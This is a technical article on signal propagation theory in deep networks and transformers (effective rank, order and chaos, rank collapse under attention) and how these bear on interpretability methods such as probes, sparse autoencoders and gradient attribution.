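# What signal propagation theory of deep networks implies for interpreting internal representations

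## The quantities the theory tracks and the methods that depend on them

Signal propagation theory calculates how a neural network transforms its inputs from layer to layer, usually before training, while the weights are still random. Its main practical use is choosing starting weights with which a very deep network can train. Interpretability researchers mostly study trained networks, trying to work out what the intermediate layers represent and how those representations produce the output. Both fields study the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. If many layers make all such lists alike, or stop small differences from reaching the output, a method that reads or traces them has less information to use. How much less depends on the kind of information loss, and the literature uses the same few words ("rank", "collapse", "effective dimension") for several kinds.

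### Networks and transformer blocks

A deep network is a chain of layers. Weng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, write one step of the chain, in slightly different notation, as

h′ = W φ(h) + b

Here h is the vector at one layer and h′ is the vector at the next. W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh, that acts on each entry separately. The entries of h are the layer's activations, and the number of entries is the layer's width. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the network's error on examples.

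A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a whole text at once. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each, its embedding. From there on the model keeps one vector of d entries per token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, set out the parts of a transformer block as follows, with xₜ for the vector of token t:

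- Normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and rescales the vector to length √d. It can sit before each computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm).
- Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, aₜₛ = (Qxₜ)·(Kxₛ)/√d, with two learned matrices Q and K (query and key). A softmax turns the scores of token t into positive weights that sum to one, Aₜₛ = exp(aₜₛ) / Σᵣ exp(aₜᵣ). The output for token t is the weighted sum Σₛ Aₜₛ V xₛ, with a third learned matrix V (value).
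- The feed-forward layer computes W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ for every token on its own.
- A residual connection adds the output of attention, and later that of the feed-forward layer, to α times the vector that went in. Ordinary transformers have α = 1; theorists vary it.

Models used in practice run several attention "heads" in parallel. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each head has its own smaller Q, K and V, and another matrix projects the joined results back into the residual stream. In models that generate text, a mask also lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Attention is the only part of the block in which one token's vector can affect another's.

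### What the theory calculates

In a wide network with random weights, the length of an input's representation and its angle to other representations are predictable, even though its exact position is not. A single linear layer shows why. If the entries of a d × d matrix W are drawn independently with mean zero and variance σ²/d, then for two fixed vectors x and y, each entry of Wx is a sum of d independent random terms and has variance σ²|x|²/d. The product of matching entries of Wx and Wy has mean σ²(x·y)/d. When d is large, the average of these products over all d entries is close to that mean, with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. The layer therefore multiplies all lengths by about σ and leaves the angle between x and y nearly unchanged.

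A nonlinearity or random biases change the angle by an amount that again depends only on the lengths and the angle before the layer. This makes the theory tractable, because for each pair of inputs it has to track only a few numbers from layer to layer, however many weights the network has. Giorlandino and Goldt use the mean squared entry q and the overlap p = x·y/d. For vectors of equal length, p/q is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Giorlandino and Goldt recount that Poole and colleagues (2016) and later researchers compared two separate inputs when studying plain networks. In a transformer, the pair of most interest is two tokens of the same prompt.

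If the vector at one layer shifts by a small amount δ, the vector at a later layer shifts by approximately Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the later vector with respect to the earlier one. By the chain rule, the Jacobian across many layers is the product of the single-layer Jacobians. For the step h′ = Wφ(h) + b, each factor is W times a diagonal matrix holding the slopes φ′(h). With random weights, this is a product of random matrices, which mathematicians have well-developed methods for analyzing. *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews these methods and treats the Jacobian and the covariance matrix of the data as separate objects of study, a distinction that matters below. A network has dynamical isometry when it passes on small changes without stretching or shrinking them.

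These results are exact only in a limit, usually that of infinite width. Giorlandino and Goldt also let the number of tokens go to infinity, then add corrections for finite size. Weng and colleagues object to the classic approximation itself, which treats the entries of the signal as independent and identically distributed. They prove that under this assumption the correlation between a propagated signal and the original input has some probability of falling outside its possible range of −1 to 1. Their corrected version drops the assumption for the input. The objection matters most for attempts to compute how much information a layer keeps about its input. Predictions of average similarities seem more reliable. In an untrained BERT, an older transformer, the cosine similarities that Giorlandino and Goldt measured between the tokens of short stories closely followed their predicted curves.

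### Three matrices that can lose rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. A claim that a representation has "low rank" or has "collapsed" may concern any of three matrices.

The token matrix holds the activations of all tokens of one prompt at one layer, one row per token. If it is close to rank one, the tokens point in nearly the same direction, which is known as rank collapse in the transformer literature. The dataset matrix holds activations at one layer from many prompts. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures both. Its "prompt entropy" describes the token matrix, and its "dataset entropy" describes a dataset matrix with one row per prompt, the mean of that prompt's token vectors. Wang and colleagues build their dataset matrix with one row per token, ten million rows in all. The Jacobian instead describes how the network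 would respond to a small change in its activations.

An example with two-entry vectors (a, b) shows that the three quantities can vary separately. It uses two prompts, A and B, of two tokens each, and two possible layers. The pass-through layer leaves (a, b) unchanged. The squashing layer keeps a and replaces b with tanh(10b). When b is 1 or −1, as it is in these prompts, the squashing layer returns the same value to eight decimal places, so both layers give the same outputs. But tanh(10b) is almost flat at those points, with a slope of about 0.00000008, so the squashing layer almost erases a small change in b.

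| Tokens of A | Tokens of B | Layer | Each token matrix | Dataset matrix (prompt means) | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (1, −1) | pass-through | rank 1 | rank 2 | rank 2 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (1, −1) | squashing | rank 1 | rank 2 | nearly rank 1 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | pass-through | rank 2 | rank 1 | rank 2 |

The top two rows have identical activations and differ only in the Jacobian. In the bottom row, the tokens within each prompt are as different as possible, yet both prompts have the mean (1, 0), so the matrix of prompt means cannot distinguish them. A dataset matrix with one row per token would have rank two there, so the term "dataset matrix" is ambiguous unless its rows are specified. Skean and colleagues derive a link between prompt entropy and dataset entropy, but they assume inputs drawn evenly from all directions and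 a model that treats all directions alike, which excludes cases like this one.

### Effective rank and its two normalisations

A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, however small. It is of little use on measured data, because noise makes nearly every matrix full rank, so researchers look at the sizes of the singular values instead.

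*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a measure of rank that takes the sizes of the singular values into account. To calculate it, one divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives the shares pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ, and then takes the entropy of the shares, H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. The effective rank is exp(H). It equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, equals the exact rank if all the nonzero values are the same size, and otherwise lies between 1 and the exact rank.

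Many later papers square the singular values first and use pₖ = σₖ² / Σⱼ σⱼ². When the rows of a dataset matrix have mean zero, σₖ is proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along a direction and σₖ² to their variance. The original pₖ is therefore that direction's share of the summed standard deviations, and the squared version is its share of the total variance. Roy and Vetterli noted that most properties of their measure still hold under a different norm, with minor modifications. Applying the original formula to a covariance matrix also gives the squared version for the data, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are, up to a constant, the squares of those of the data.

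Squaring the singular values can change the effective rank considerably. Take a matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1. The unsquared values sum to 109, so the large one has a share of 10/109, about 9 per cent, and each of the others has 1/109. The entropy is 4.48 and the effective rank is about 88. The squared values sum to 199, so the large one has a share of 100/199, just over half. The entropy falls to 2.98 and the effective rank to about 20. Centring also affects the result. If the large value came entirely from a mean vector that all rows share, subtracting the mean would leave 99 equal values and an effective rank of 99, whether or not the values are squared.

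Other definitions have the same or similar names. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) defines "EffRank" as the sum of the squared values divided by the largest one. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses the squared entropy version for effective rank and also reports a participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴.

| Measure | Value in the example | Where it occurs |
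|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 100 | |
| Exponential of entropy, unsquared | 88 | Roy and Vetterli; Wang and colleagues |
| Exponential of entropy, squared | 20 | Fernando and Guitchounts; Skean and colleagues (as an entropy) |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | Fernando and Guitchounts |
| One over the largest squared share | 2.0 | *The Geometry of Ignorance* |

Specialists get this wrong too. Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that Roy and Vetterli's effective rank never exceeds the exponential of their own entropy, which they compute from squared singular values. In the example, the effective rank is 88 and the exponential of the entropy is 20, which contradicts the theorem. Their proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both sum to one, which is possible only if there is a single nonzero value. Squaring shifts weight towards the large values, so the inequality should be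 reversed. The entropies they measured in real models do not depend on the theorem.

Confusing the effective rank of a dataset matrix with that of a Jacobian could seriously mislead readers about Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 4,096 entries per token vector. Wang and colleagues measured a dataset matrix from its residual stream and put the effective rank at around 90 per cent of the full dimension, or roughly 3,700. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the Jacobian from the first layer to the last and reported an effective rank of 6.7. The results don't contradict each other, because they describe different matrices, but their ratio means little because they were also calculated differently. Wang and colleagues used unsquared values of mean-centred activations. Fernando and Guitchounts used squared values and kept only the 512 largest at each multiplication, and both choices lower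 the result.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution

Three questions about an intermediate layer are easily confused: whether its activations contain some piece of information, whether a given method can read it, and whether the network uses it. Activations can contain information that the method cannot read or that the network does not use. The main interpretability methods differ in which of these questions they help answer and in which matrix they depend on.

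A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true or what part of speech a word is. Given the rows of a dataset matrix and a label for each, training fits a direction w and a threshold, and the sign of w·h + c is the prediction. Researchers assume that the property varies along a direction strongly enough to stand out. In principle, a probe can also use a faint direction, since if a layer shrinks the direction a thousandfold, a thousandfold larger w makes up for it. In practice, rounding, noise and penalties on large weights make faint directions harder to detect, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is gone. A successful probe shows that the information is there and readable, but not whether any later layer uses it. Researchers also need to probe a randomly initialised model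 for comparison, because otherwise they cannot know how much of a score training accounts for. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability tools, linear probes on randomly initialised models typically had substantially lower accuracy than probes on trained ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, much wider than its input, that learns without labels to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units. In the TopK variant that Wang and colleagues describe, the encoder computes z = TopK(Wₑx + bₑ), which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder returns x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 64 hidden units for every entry of x and let 32 units be active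 at a time. Researchers hope that each hidden unit stands for one concept. This hope rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions of which few are active at once. Wang and colleagues point out that the practical success of SAEs does not directly test that hypothesis. Because the loss is a squared distance, an SAE can also reduce it more by reconstructing high-variance directions than low-variance ones, regardless of their role in the network. Like a probe, an SAE takes the dataset matrix as input, and a good reconstruction does not by itself show that the network uses the features.

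Attribution methods start from an output, such as the score of the next word, and divide responsibility for it among input tokens, activations or components of the network. The simplest use the gradient. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to an activation vector h, then a small shift δ in h changes the output by about g·δ, and each entry of h is credited with its share of that change. Because g is the gradient at the last layer multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the layers in between, any direction that the Jacobian suppresses receives almost no credit. This can be misleading. If the output is the second entry of the squashing layer above, its gradient with respect to b is about 0.00000008, which suggests that b hardly matters, yet changing b from 1 to −1 flips the output. A probe on the same activations would recover b without error. Gradient attribution is reliable only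 when the network is close to linear over the range of changes one cares about, and here it is not. Other methods replace an activation and rerun the network, or trace a computation through particular attention heads and feed-forward layers. Replacement does not require changes to be small, but its result depends on the replacement the researcher chooses.

### Two random baselines

All three methods can return plausible results on a network that has learned nothing, so researchers also run them on two kinds of random network for comparison. A step-0 model has the weights that the network had before its first training step, which are public for some open models, including Pythia and OLMo. A norm-matched random model has random weights with the same statistics as the trained ones. For each weight matrix, Heap and colleagues computed the mean and variance of the trained entries and drew new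 entries from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. This keeps the scale of each matrix but destroys any pattern learned in training. They made one version with new embeddings and one with the trained embeddings. The second version retains some of what the network learned, because trained embeddings carry learned similarities between words into the random layers.

A step-0 model and a norm-matched model, whose random weights have the trained scale, may behave differently because training changes the size of weights as well as their pattern. If a token's residual vector has length 1 and a random layer adds a vector of length s at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 1/√(1 + s²). This is 0.995 for s = 0.1 and 0.71 for s = 1. OLMo 3 7B at step 0 looks like the small-s case. Fernando and Guitchounts found that beyond the first layer the eigenvalues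 of its single-layer Jacobians cluster near one, as they would if each layer left small perturbations almost unchanged. Attention is even more sensitive to scale, since doubling both Q and K quadruples the scores. Small scores make the softmax nearly uniform over the prompt, while large ones concentrate it on a few tokens, and Giorlandino and Goldt derive a sharp threshold between the two regimes for very long sequences. Rescaling a step-0 network's random weights to the trained scale could move it across that threshold.

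On several measures of SAE quality, Heap and colleagues found that their norm-matched models resembled the trained ones more than the step-0 models did, most visibly in the larger networks. They suggest that differing weight norms are the reason, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a difference between a trained network and its step-0 model may reflect only larger weights. A difference from a norm-matched model is better evidence of learned structure, but that structure could be anything beyond the mean and variance of each matrix, including a few outsized singular values that have little to do with any concept.

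## Degenerate representations in random feed-forward networks

A layer's representation is degenerate when nearly all pairs of inputs are equally similar in it, so the similarities can no longer be used to tell which inputs were originally alike. In a plain feed-forward network with random weights, how quickly this happens with depth depends on the nonlinearity, the variance of the weights (σ_w²/d for a layer of width d), and the variance of the biases (σ_b²).

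### The length map and the correlation map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what one random layer does to the length of a vector and to the angle between two vectors. If we hold the vector h at the previous layer fixed, each entry of Wφ(h) + b is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too. Its variance is σ_w² times the average of φ(hⱼ)² over the d entries, plus σ_b². In a wide layer that average is close to its expected value, and the mean squared entry q follows the length map

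q′ = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian number and E denotes an average over it. With tanh, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers.

The same reasoning works for the products of matching entries of two vectors. Once both lengths have settled, the cosine similarity c of two inputs follows the correlation map

C(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u and v are Gaussian with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so C(1) = 1. The fate of nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point:

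χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Suppose two vectors differ by a small δ. The nonlinearity turns the difference into φ′(h)δ, entry by entry. The random weights then multiply its squared length by σ_w² on average, and the biases cancel, so each layer multiplies the squared distance by χ. For vectors of equal length, the squared distance is proportional to 1 − c, so each layer multiplies 1 − c by χ as well. Poole and colleagues point out that χ is also the average factor by which one layer's Jacobian stretches the squared length of a small random change.

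### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

If χ is below one, the network is in the ordered phase. Similarity one is the only stable value, so the representations of all inputs converge to a single direction. If χ is above one, the network is in the chaotic phase. The representations of near-identical inputs move apart, and the similarity between any two distinct inputs converges to the same value c*, which is below one. Large weights lower c* towards zero, while biases raise it because they are the same for every input. Poole and colleagues found that similarities take about 20 layers to approach their final value, much longer than lengths do.

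They also sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. In the ordered phase, the circle contracted. In the chaotic phase, it became tangled within ten layers, and its singular values became more even. So a random network can raise the effective rank of a dataset matrix while destroying the relation between neighbouring inputs. This is one reason not to treat high effective rank as a sign of rich content.

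Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the slope into a depth. In the ordered phase the gap 1 − c eventually decays like e^(−l/ξ) over l layers, with depth scale

ξ = −1/ln χ

For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers. For χ = 0.99 it is about 100, and at χ = 1 it is infinite. In the chaotic phase, the slope at c* replaces χ in this calculation. Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify small images and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the gap has shrunk to e⁻⁶, or 0.25 per cent, of its original size. χ also determines how gradients change during backpropagation, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

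Interpretability researchers study networks that trained successfully, and plain networks far inside either phase mostly fail to train. The theory's worst cases are therefore rare among the networks these researchers want to interpret.

Depth by itself does not prevent training either. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional image networks with 10,000 layers and no skip connections by initializing them on the boundary, with weight matrices that preserve length. The two vectors in their theory belong to two positions in the same image. Even on the boundary, ordinary random filters remove most differences between positions, so they had to concentrate the initial weights at the centre of each filter to preserve those differences. Attention can similarly reduce differences between the tokens of a prompt, by a different mechanism.

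On the boundary, similarities still converge, but slowly. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the next term of the expansion for smooth nonlinearities. One layer reduces the gap ε = 1 − c to ε − κε², where κ depends on how curved the nonlinearity is over the range of its inputs. After l layers, a starting gap ε₀ becomes ε₀/(1 + κε₀l), which tends to 1/(κl) regardless of ε₀. The boundary preserves only infinitesimal distances, so pairs that started out very different end up nearly as close as pairs that started out alike.

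### The ReLU map from orthogonal inputs

The ReLU function, φ(x) = max(0, x), makes a good worked example because its correlation map has a closed form and does not depend on length. The standard scaling is σ_w² = 2 with no biases. ReLU sets half of the entries to zero and so halves the mean square, and the factor of two makes up for it. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, state the map as

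C(c) = (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) · c) / π

For orthogonal inputs, c = 0 and C(0) = 1/π, about 0.32. The inputs had nothing in common, but ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two output vectors share a positive component. Applying the map again and again gives:

| Layer | Similarity c | Angle | Distance relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° | 1.01 |
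| 3 | 0.605 | 53° | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.681 | 47° | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29° | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.085 |

The last column is √(2(1 − c)), the distance between two vectors of equal length, divided by that length. Martens and colleagues note that by layer 100 the map has squeezed the range from −1 to 1 into the interval from 0.996 to 1.

The slope of this map at one is exactly 1, so the network sits on the boundary and the decay is not exponential. Writing the map in terms of the angle θ shows the rate:

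cos θ′ = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

For small θ the last term is about θ³/(3π), which gives θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π). Each layer therefore increases 1/θ by about 1/(3π), so after many layers θ ≈ 3π/l and the gap is 1 − c ≈ θ²/2 ≈ 9π²/(2l²). Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) prove this rate in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*. They also prove that the gap shrinks more slowly, like 1/l, for smooth nonlinearities on the boundary. At layer 100 the formula 3π/l gives a relative distance of 0.094, a little above the 0.085 in the table, because the correction terms shrink slowly.

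### Degenerate maps and Deep Kernel Shaping

Martens and colleagues call the correlation map of a whole network "degenerate" if it sends nearly all similarities between −1 and 1 into a small region around one value, c*. They prove that repeating the same layer eventually brings the similarity of any two inputs close to c*, unless the layer's map is the identity or the inputs are exactly identical or opposite. In the "collapsing" case, c* = 1, and later layers receive almost the same vector for every input, so they can learn little more than a constant. In the "exploding" case, c* is clearly below 1, and later layers can still distinguish the inputs. They may even fit the training data, but what they learn does not generalize to new examples because the similarity of two outputs is unrelated to that of the inputs.

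Effective rank is a poor detector of this condition because it depends heavily on centring. For 100 vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9964, the effective rank of the dataset matrix, computed from squared singular values, is 1.04 before subtracting the mean row and 99 after. Orthogonal inputs reach roughly this similarity after 100 ReLU layers.

Deep Kernel Shaping, the method that Martens and colleagues propose, keeps the map of the whole network close to the identity. It relies on a theorem about two easily computed values, C(0) and C′(1). If C(0) = 0, so that orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal, then C(c) differs from c by at most 2(C′(1) − 1) for every c. By the chain rule, the slope at one for a chain of D layers is the product of the layers' slopes, so to keep the network's slope at ζ, each layer needs a slope of ζ^(1/D). For 100 layers and ζ = 1.5, their usual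 choice, each layer's slope is about 1.004.

To reach these values they replace each activation function φ(u) by

γ(φ(αu + β) + δ)

and solve for the four constants. One condition sets the slope and another makes C(0) zero. The other two keep the mean squared entry at one and stop errors in it from growing. For tanh in a 100-layer network, α comes out at 0.09 and γ at 14.9, so the network uses a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve and magnifies the result. The neighbouring weights and biases could absorb all four constants, so the set of functions that the network can represent stays the same. The danger on the other side is a network so close to linear that training never makes use of its nonlinearity. In their tests with 100 layers, ζ = 1.01 and ζ = 100 both trained at competitive speed, while 1.001 and 10,000 were much slower.

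Skip connections flatten the map in another way. When a layer adds its input, with weight w, to the output of a branch, with weight v, the similarity after the sum is w²c + v²C(c), provided that w² + v² = 1. With w² = 0.9 and a ReLU branch, one layer raises the similarity of orthogonal inputs to 0.032 instead of 0.318. The small-angle calculation now gives a relative distance of 3π/(v²l). The decay has the same form as before, but inputs in this example take ten times as many layers to become equally close. Hayou and colleagues likewise find the 1/l² rate, with a different constant, in ordinary ReLU residual networks.

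Layer normalisation can have a much stronger effect, depending on where it is placed. According to Martens and colleagues' formula, subtracting the mean entry right after a ReLU layer changes the layer's map to (C(c) − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π). Orthogonal inputs then stay orthogonal, but the map's slope at c = 1 rises from 1 to 1.47, which puts the network in the chaotic phase. Subtracting the mean before the ReLU hardly affects similarities, because the mean there is already near zero.

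Using Deep Kernel Shaping and an optimiser that takes account of curvature, Martens and colleagues trained image classifiers without skip connections or normalisation about as fast as standard residual networks. Accuracy on new images was a few percentage points lower. The method suits ReLU badly because rescaling ReLU's input only rescales its output, which makes one of the method's four constants redundant. In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) adapted the method to ReLU-like functions and reached accuracies competitive with residual networks of the same size. These experiments support the claim that degenerate maps obstruct training, because removing the degeneracy removed most of the difficulty. The results don't extend to transformers, because Martens and colleagues had no one-dimensional map for self-attention.

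### Whether a probe at great depth must fail

The shrinking distances suggest an argument against probing very deep layers. A probe has to separate two classes, but the distance between their activations falls with depth while the readout noise does not. Beyond some depth, the noise must hide the difference and the probe must fail.

The maps make it possible to calculate that depth. Let each class consist of a single vector, and let noise shift a measured vector along the line between the two, with a standard deviation of η times the vector's length. The best linear probe puts its threshold halfway. When the distance has shrunk to one standard deviation of the noise, even this probe gets 31 per cent of cases wrong. For a random ReLU network with standard scaling, that happens at

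l = 3π/η

In the ordered phase, the relative distance is multiplied by √χ at each layer. If it starts at one, it reaches η after l = 2ξ ln(1/η) layers.

| Noise η | ReLU, standard scaling | Ordered phase, χ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94 layers | 44 layers |
| 0.01 | 940 | 87 |
| 0.001 | 9,400 | 131 |
| 0.000001 | 9.4 million | 262 |

For the top ReLU entry, iterating the exact map from orthogonal inputs gives about 83 layers instead of 94. The difference between the columns matters more. Halving the noise doubles the usable depth on the boundary but adds only 13 layers in the ordered phase, so more precise measurement does little to weaken the argument there.

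A network with fixed weights adds no noise of its own, since its biases are the same for every input, but rounding is one possible source. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, changes each entry by at most about 0.4 per cent. If the errors in different entries are independent, only a small part of them falls along any one direction, and η is the error per entry divided by √d. At width 4,096 this gives η ≈ 0.00006 and a depth of about 150,000 ReLU layers. If the network rounds at every layer and the errors add up independently, the condition becomes 3π/l = η√l, and the depth drops to about 2,900. In the ordered phase with χ = 0.9, the depth is only 184 layers even if the network rounds just once.

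Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, is a more disruptive kind of noise. It switches off different entries in two copies of the same input, so similarity one is no longer a fixed point. Schoenholz and colleagues found that dropping just 1 per cent of entries limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. However, researchers normally turn dropout off before collecting activations. Weng and colleagues treat networks more generally as noisy channels, and prove that a lower bound on the information a signal carries about the input is greatest at dynamical isometry. These results show which starting weights are best for a given amount of noise, but they don't determine that amount.

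Rescaling the activations or giving the probe larger weights makes up for a small distance but magnifies any noise already present by the same factor.

Depth also causes a loss that rescaling cannot undo. Suppose two members of one class start with similarity 0.872 and members of different classes start orthogonal. In the table of ReLU similarities, an orthogonal pair reaches 0.872 at layer 10, so the pair from the same class stays ten layers ahead. At the input, the distance between members of different classes is 2.8 times the distance between members of the same class. At layer 100 the two distances are 0.085 and 0.078, a ratio of 1.09. A probe trained on many examples can average over them, but the distance between the class means has fallen from 1.32 times the vector length to about 0.034 times. It keeps falling roughly like l^(−3/2), faster than the distance between two individual inputs.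 The calculation with one vector per class therefore overstates how well probes that have to generalise can do.

In the chaotic phase, any two distinct inputs end up a fixed distance apart instead of converging, so a probe can separate any small set of training examples. It fails on new examples because two members of the same class become as dissimilar as two unrelated inputs, and more precise measurement would not change that.

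The assumption of infinite width seems to matter least for networks of ordinary proportions. Caesar shows that at finite width the logarithm of the squared distance between two close inputs follows a random walk whose average step per layer is ln χ + a/d, where d is the width and a is a negative constant. For tanh networks on the infinite-width boundary with σ_b² = 0.05, a is −1.68. At width 64, the typical squared distance falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value over 96 layers, whereas under the infinite-width theory it would stay constant. At width 4,096 and 32 layers, the proportions of Llama 3.1 8B, the same formula gives a fall of about 1 per cent. The average over many networks behaves differently from the typical network because it is dominated by a few networks in which the distance grows. Caesar attributes earlier disagreements about finite width to this difference. Rigorous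 guarantees are much weaker than the simulation results. The best bounds known to Martens and colleagues require width to grow exponentially with depth, and they consider those bounds far too pessimistic.

The assumption that the weights are independent matters most. The factor χ is an average over directions, and it describes the direction between two classes only if the weight matrix was drawn independently of that direction. Training breaks this condition because it adjusts the weights in response to the activations and labels. In the ordered phase with χ = 0.9, a random layer shrinks distances by about 5 per cent. A trained layer could cancel this shrinkage by stretching the one direction that separates the classes by slightly more than 5 per cent, and χ would barely change because it is averaged over thousands of directions.

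## Rank collapse among the tokens of a prompt

In a feed-forward network, the vectors for different inputs can become more similar with depth. In a transformer, the vectors for tokens within a single prompt can also become more similar, because attention replaces each one with an average over the prompt. The end point is rank collapse, where the matrix of token vectors has rank one.

### Why repeated attention averages tokens together

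Without a skip connection, the output for a token is the value matrix V applied to a weighted average of the token vectors. Take two tokens, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the first gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to the pair, and the second gives 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between the two averages is

(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) − (0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂) = 0.3(x₁ − x₂)

One layer has shrunk the difference to 30 per cent of its original size. V acts on both averages in the same way, and a random V stretches all directions by about the same factor, so it doesn't restore the difference. Ten layers with these weights would leave 0.3¹⁰ of the original difference, or about six millionths.

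In practice, the process accelerates. As the tokens become more alike, their queries do too, so the tokens distribute their attention more similarly and the factor of 0.3 falls towards zero.

### The theorem for attention alone

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, made this argument exact for a network consisting only of attention layers. Their measure of the differences among tokens is the residual, res(X) = X − 1xᵀ, which is the token matrix after subtracting from every row the one vector x that leaves the smallest remainder. It is zero when all tokens are identical. They measure its size with ‖M‖ = √(‖M‖₁‖M‖_∞), where the two norms are the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values. For L layers with H heads each, the theorem is

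‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ (4BH/√d_qk)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X₀)‖^(3^L)

Here d_qk is the dimension of the query and key vectors. In every head, the norm of the combined query and key matrix times the norm of the combined value and output matrix is at most B. The theorem assumes no skip connections or feed-forward layers.

With c = 4BH/√d_qk and r for the size of the residual, the formula becomes √c·r_L ≤ (√c·r₀)^(3^L), so each layer cubes the bound on √c·r. Starting from 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007 after three layers. The cube arises because attention scores are products of two token vectors. When the tokens differ by r, their attention patterns differ by order r², and these patterns act on differences of size r, which gives order r³.

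But if √c·r₀ is above one, the bound grows with depth and no longer guarantees collapse. Dong and colleagues give the condition for guaranteed collapse as 4BH < √d_qk for inputs with a small residual, so the theorem covers only prompts that are already fairly close to collapse. They call the bound pessimistic because collapse was far more widespread in their experiments. They ran 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet with the skip connections removed. All three collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. The feed-forward layers were kept but did not seem to counteract this, though removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike any in training.

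The proof also requires that every token can attend to every other, which is not the case in models that generate text. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proving that tokens still converge exponentially if there is one token that all others can reach, directly or through intermediate tokens in earlier layers. With a causal mask, that is the first token. Letting tokens attend only to near neighbours slows the convergence, because influence needs more layers to cross the prompt.

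### Skip connections and residual scaling

Real transformers add the attention output to the vector that went in. Suppose attention is uniform, so that every token receives the same average x̄, and let a be the scale of the attention branch. One layer then computes

x → x + aVx̄

Every token receives the same addition, so the differences between tokens don't change while the part they share keeps growing. If the prompt is long and V is random and preserves lengths on average, each layer multiplies the overlap p by 1 + a² and leaves q − p unchanged, where q is the mean squared entry. The ratio p/(q − p) therefore doubles at every layer when a = 1.

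Assuming uniform attention and linear feed-forward layers, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) prove in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that if a stays constant as the network gets deeper, the similarity between tokens goes to one despite the skip connections. They also prove, under the same assumptions, that if a shrinks like 1/√L, the ratio grows by only a fixed factor over the whole network and the similarity has a limit below one. The following table applies the calculation to tokens that start with a cosine similarity of 0.2, ignoring feed-forward layers.

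| Attention layers | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skip connection, post-norm | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| Skip connection, pre-norm | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Skip connection, post-norm, a = 1/√12 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

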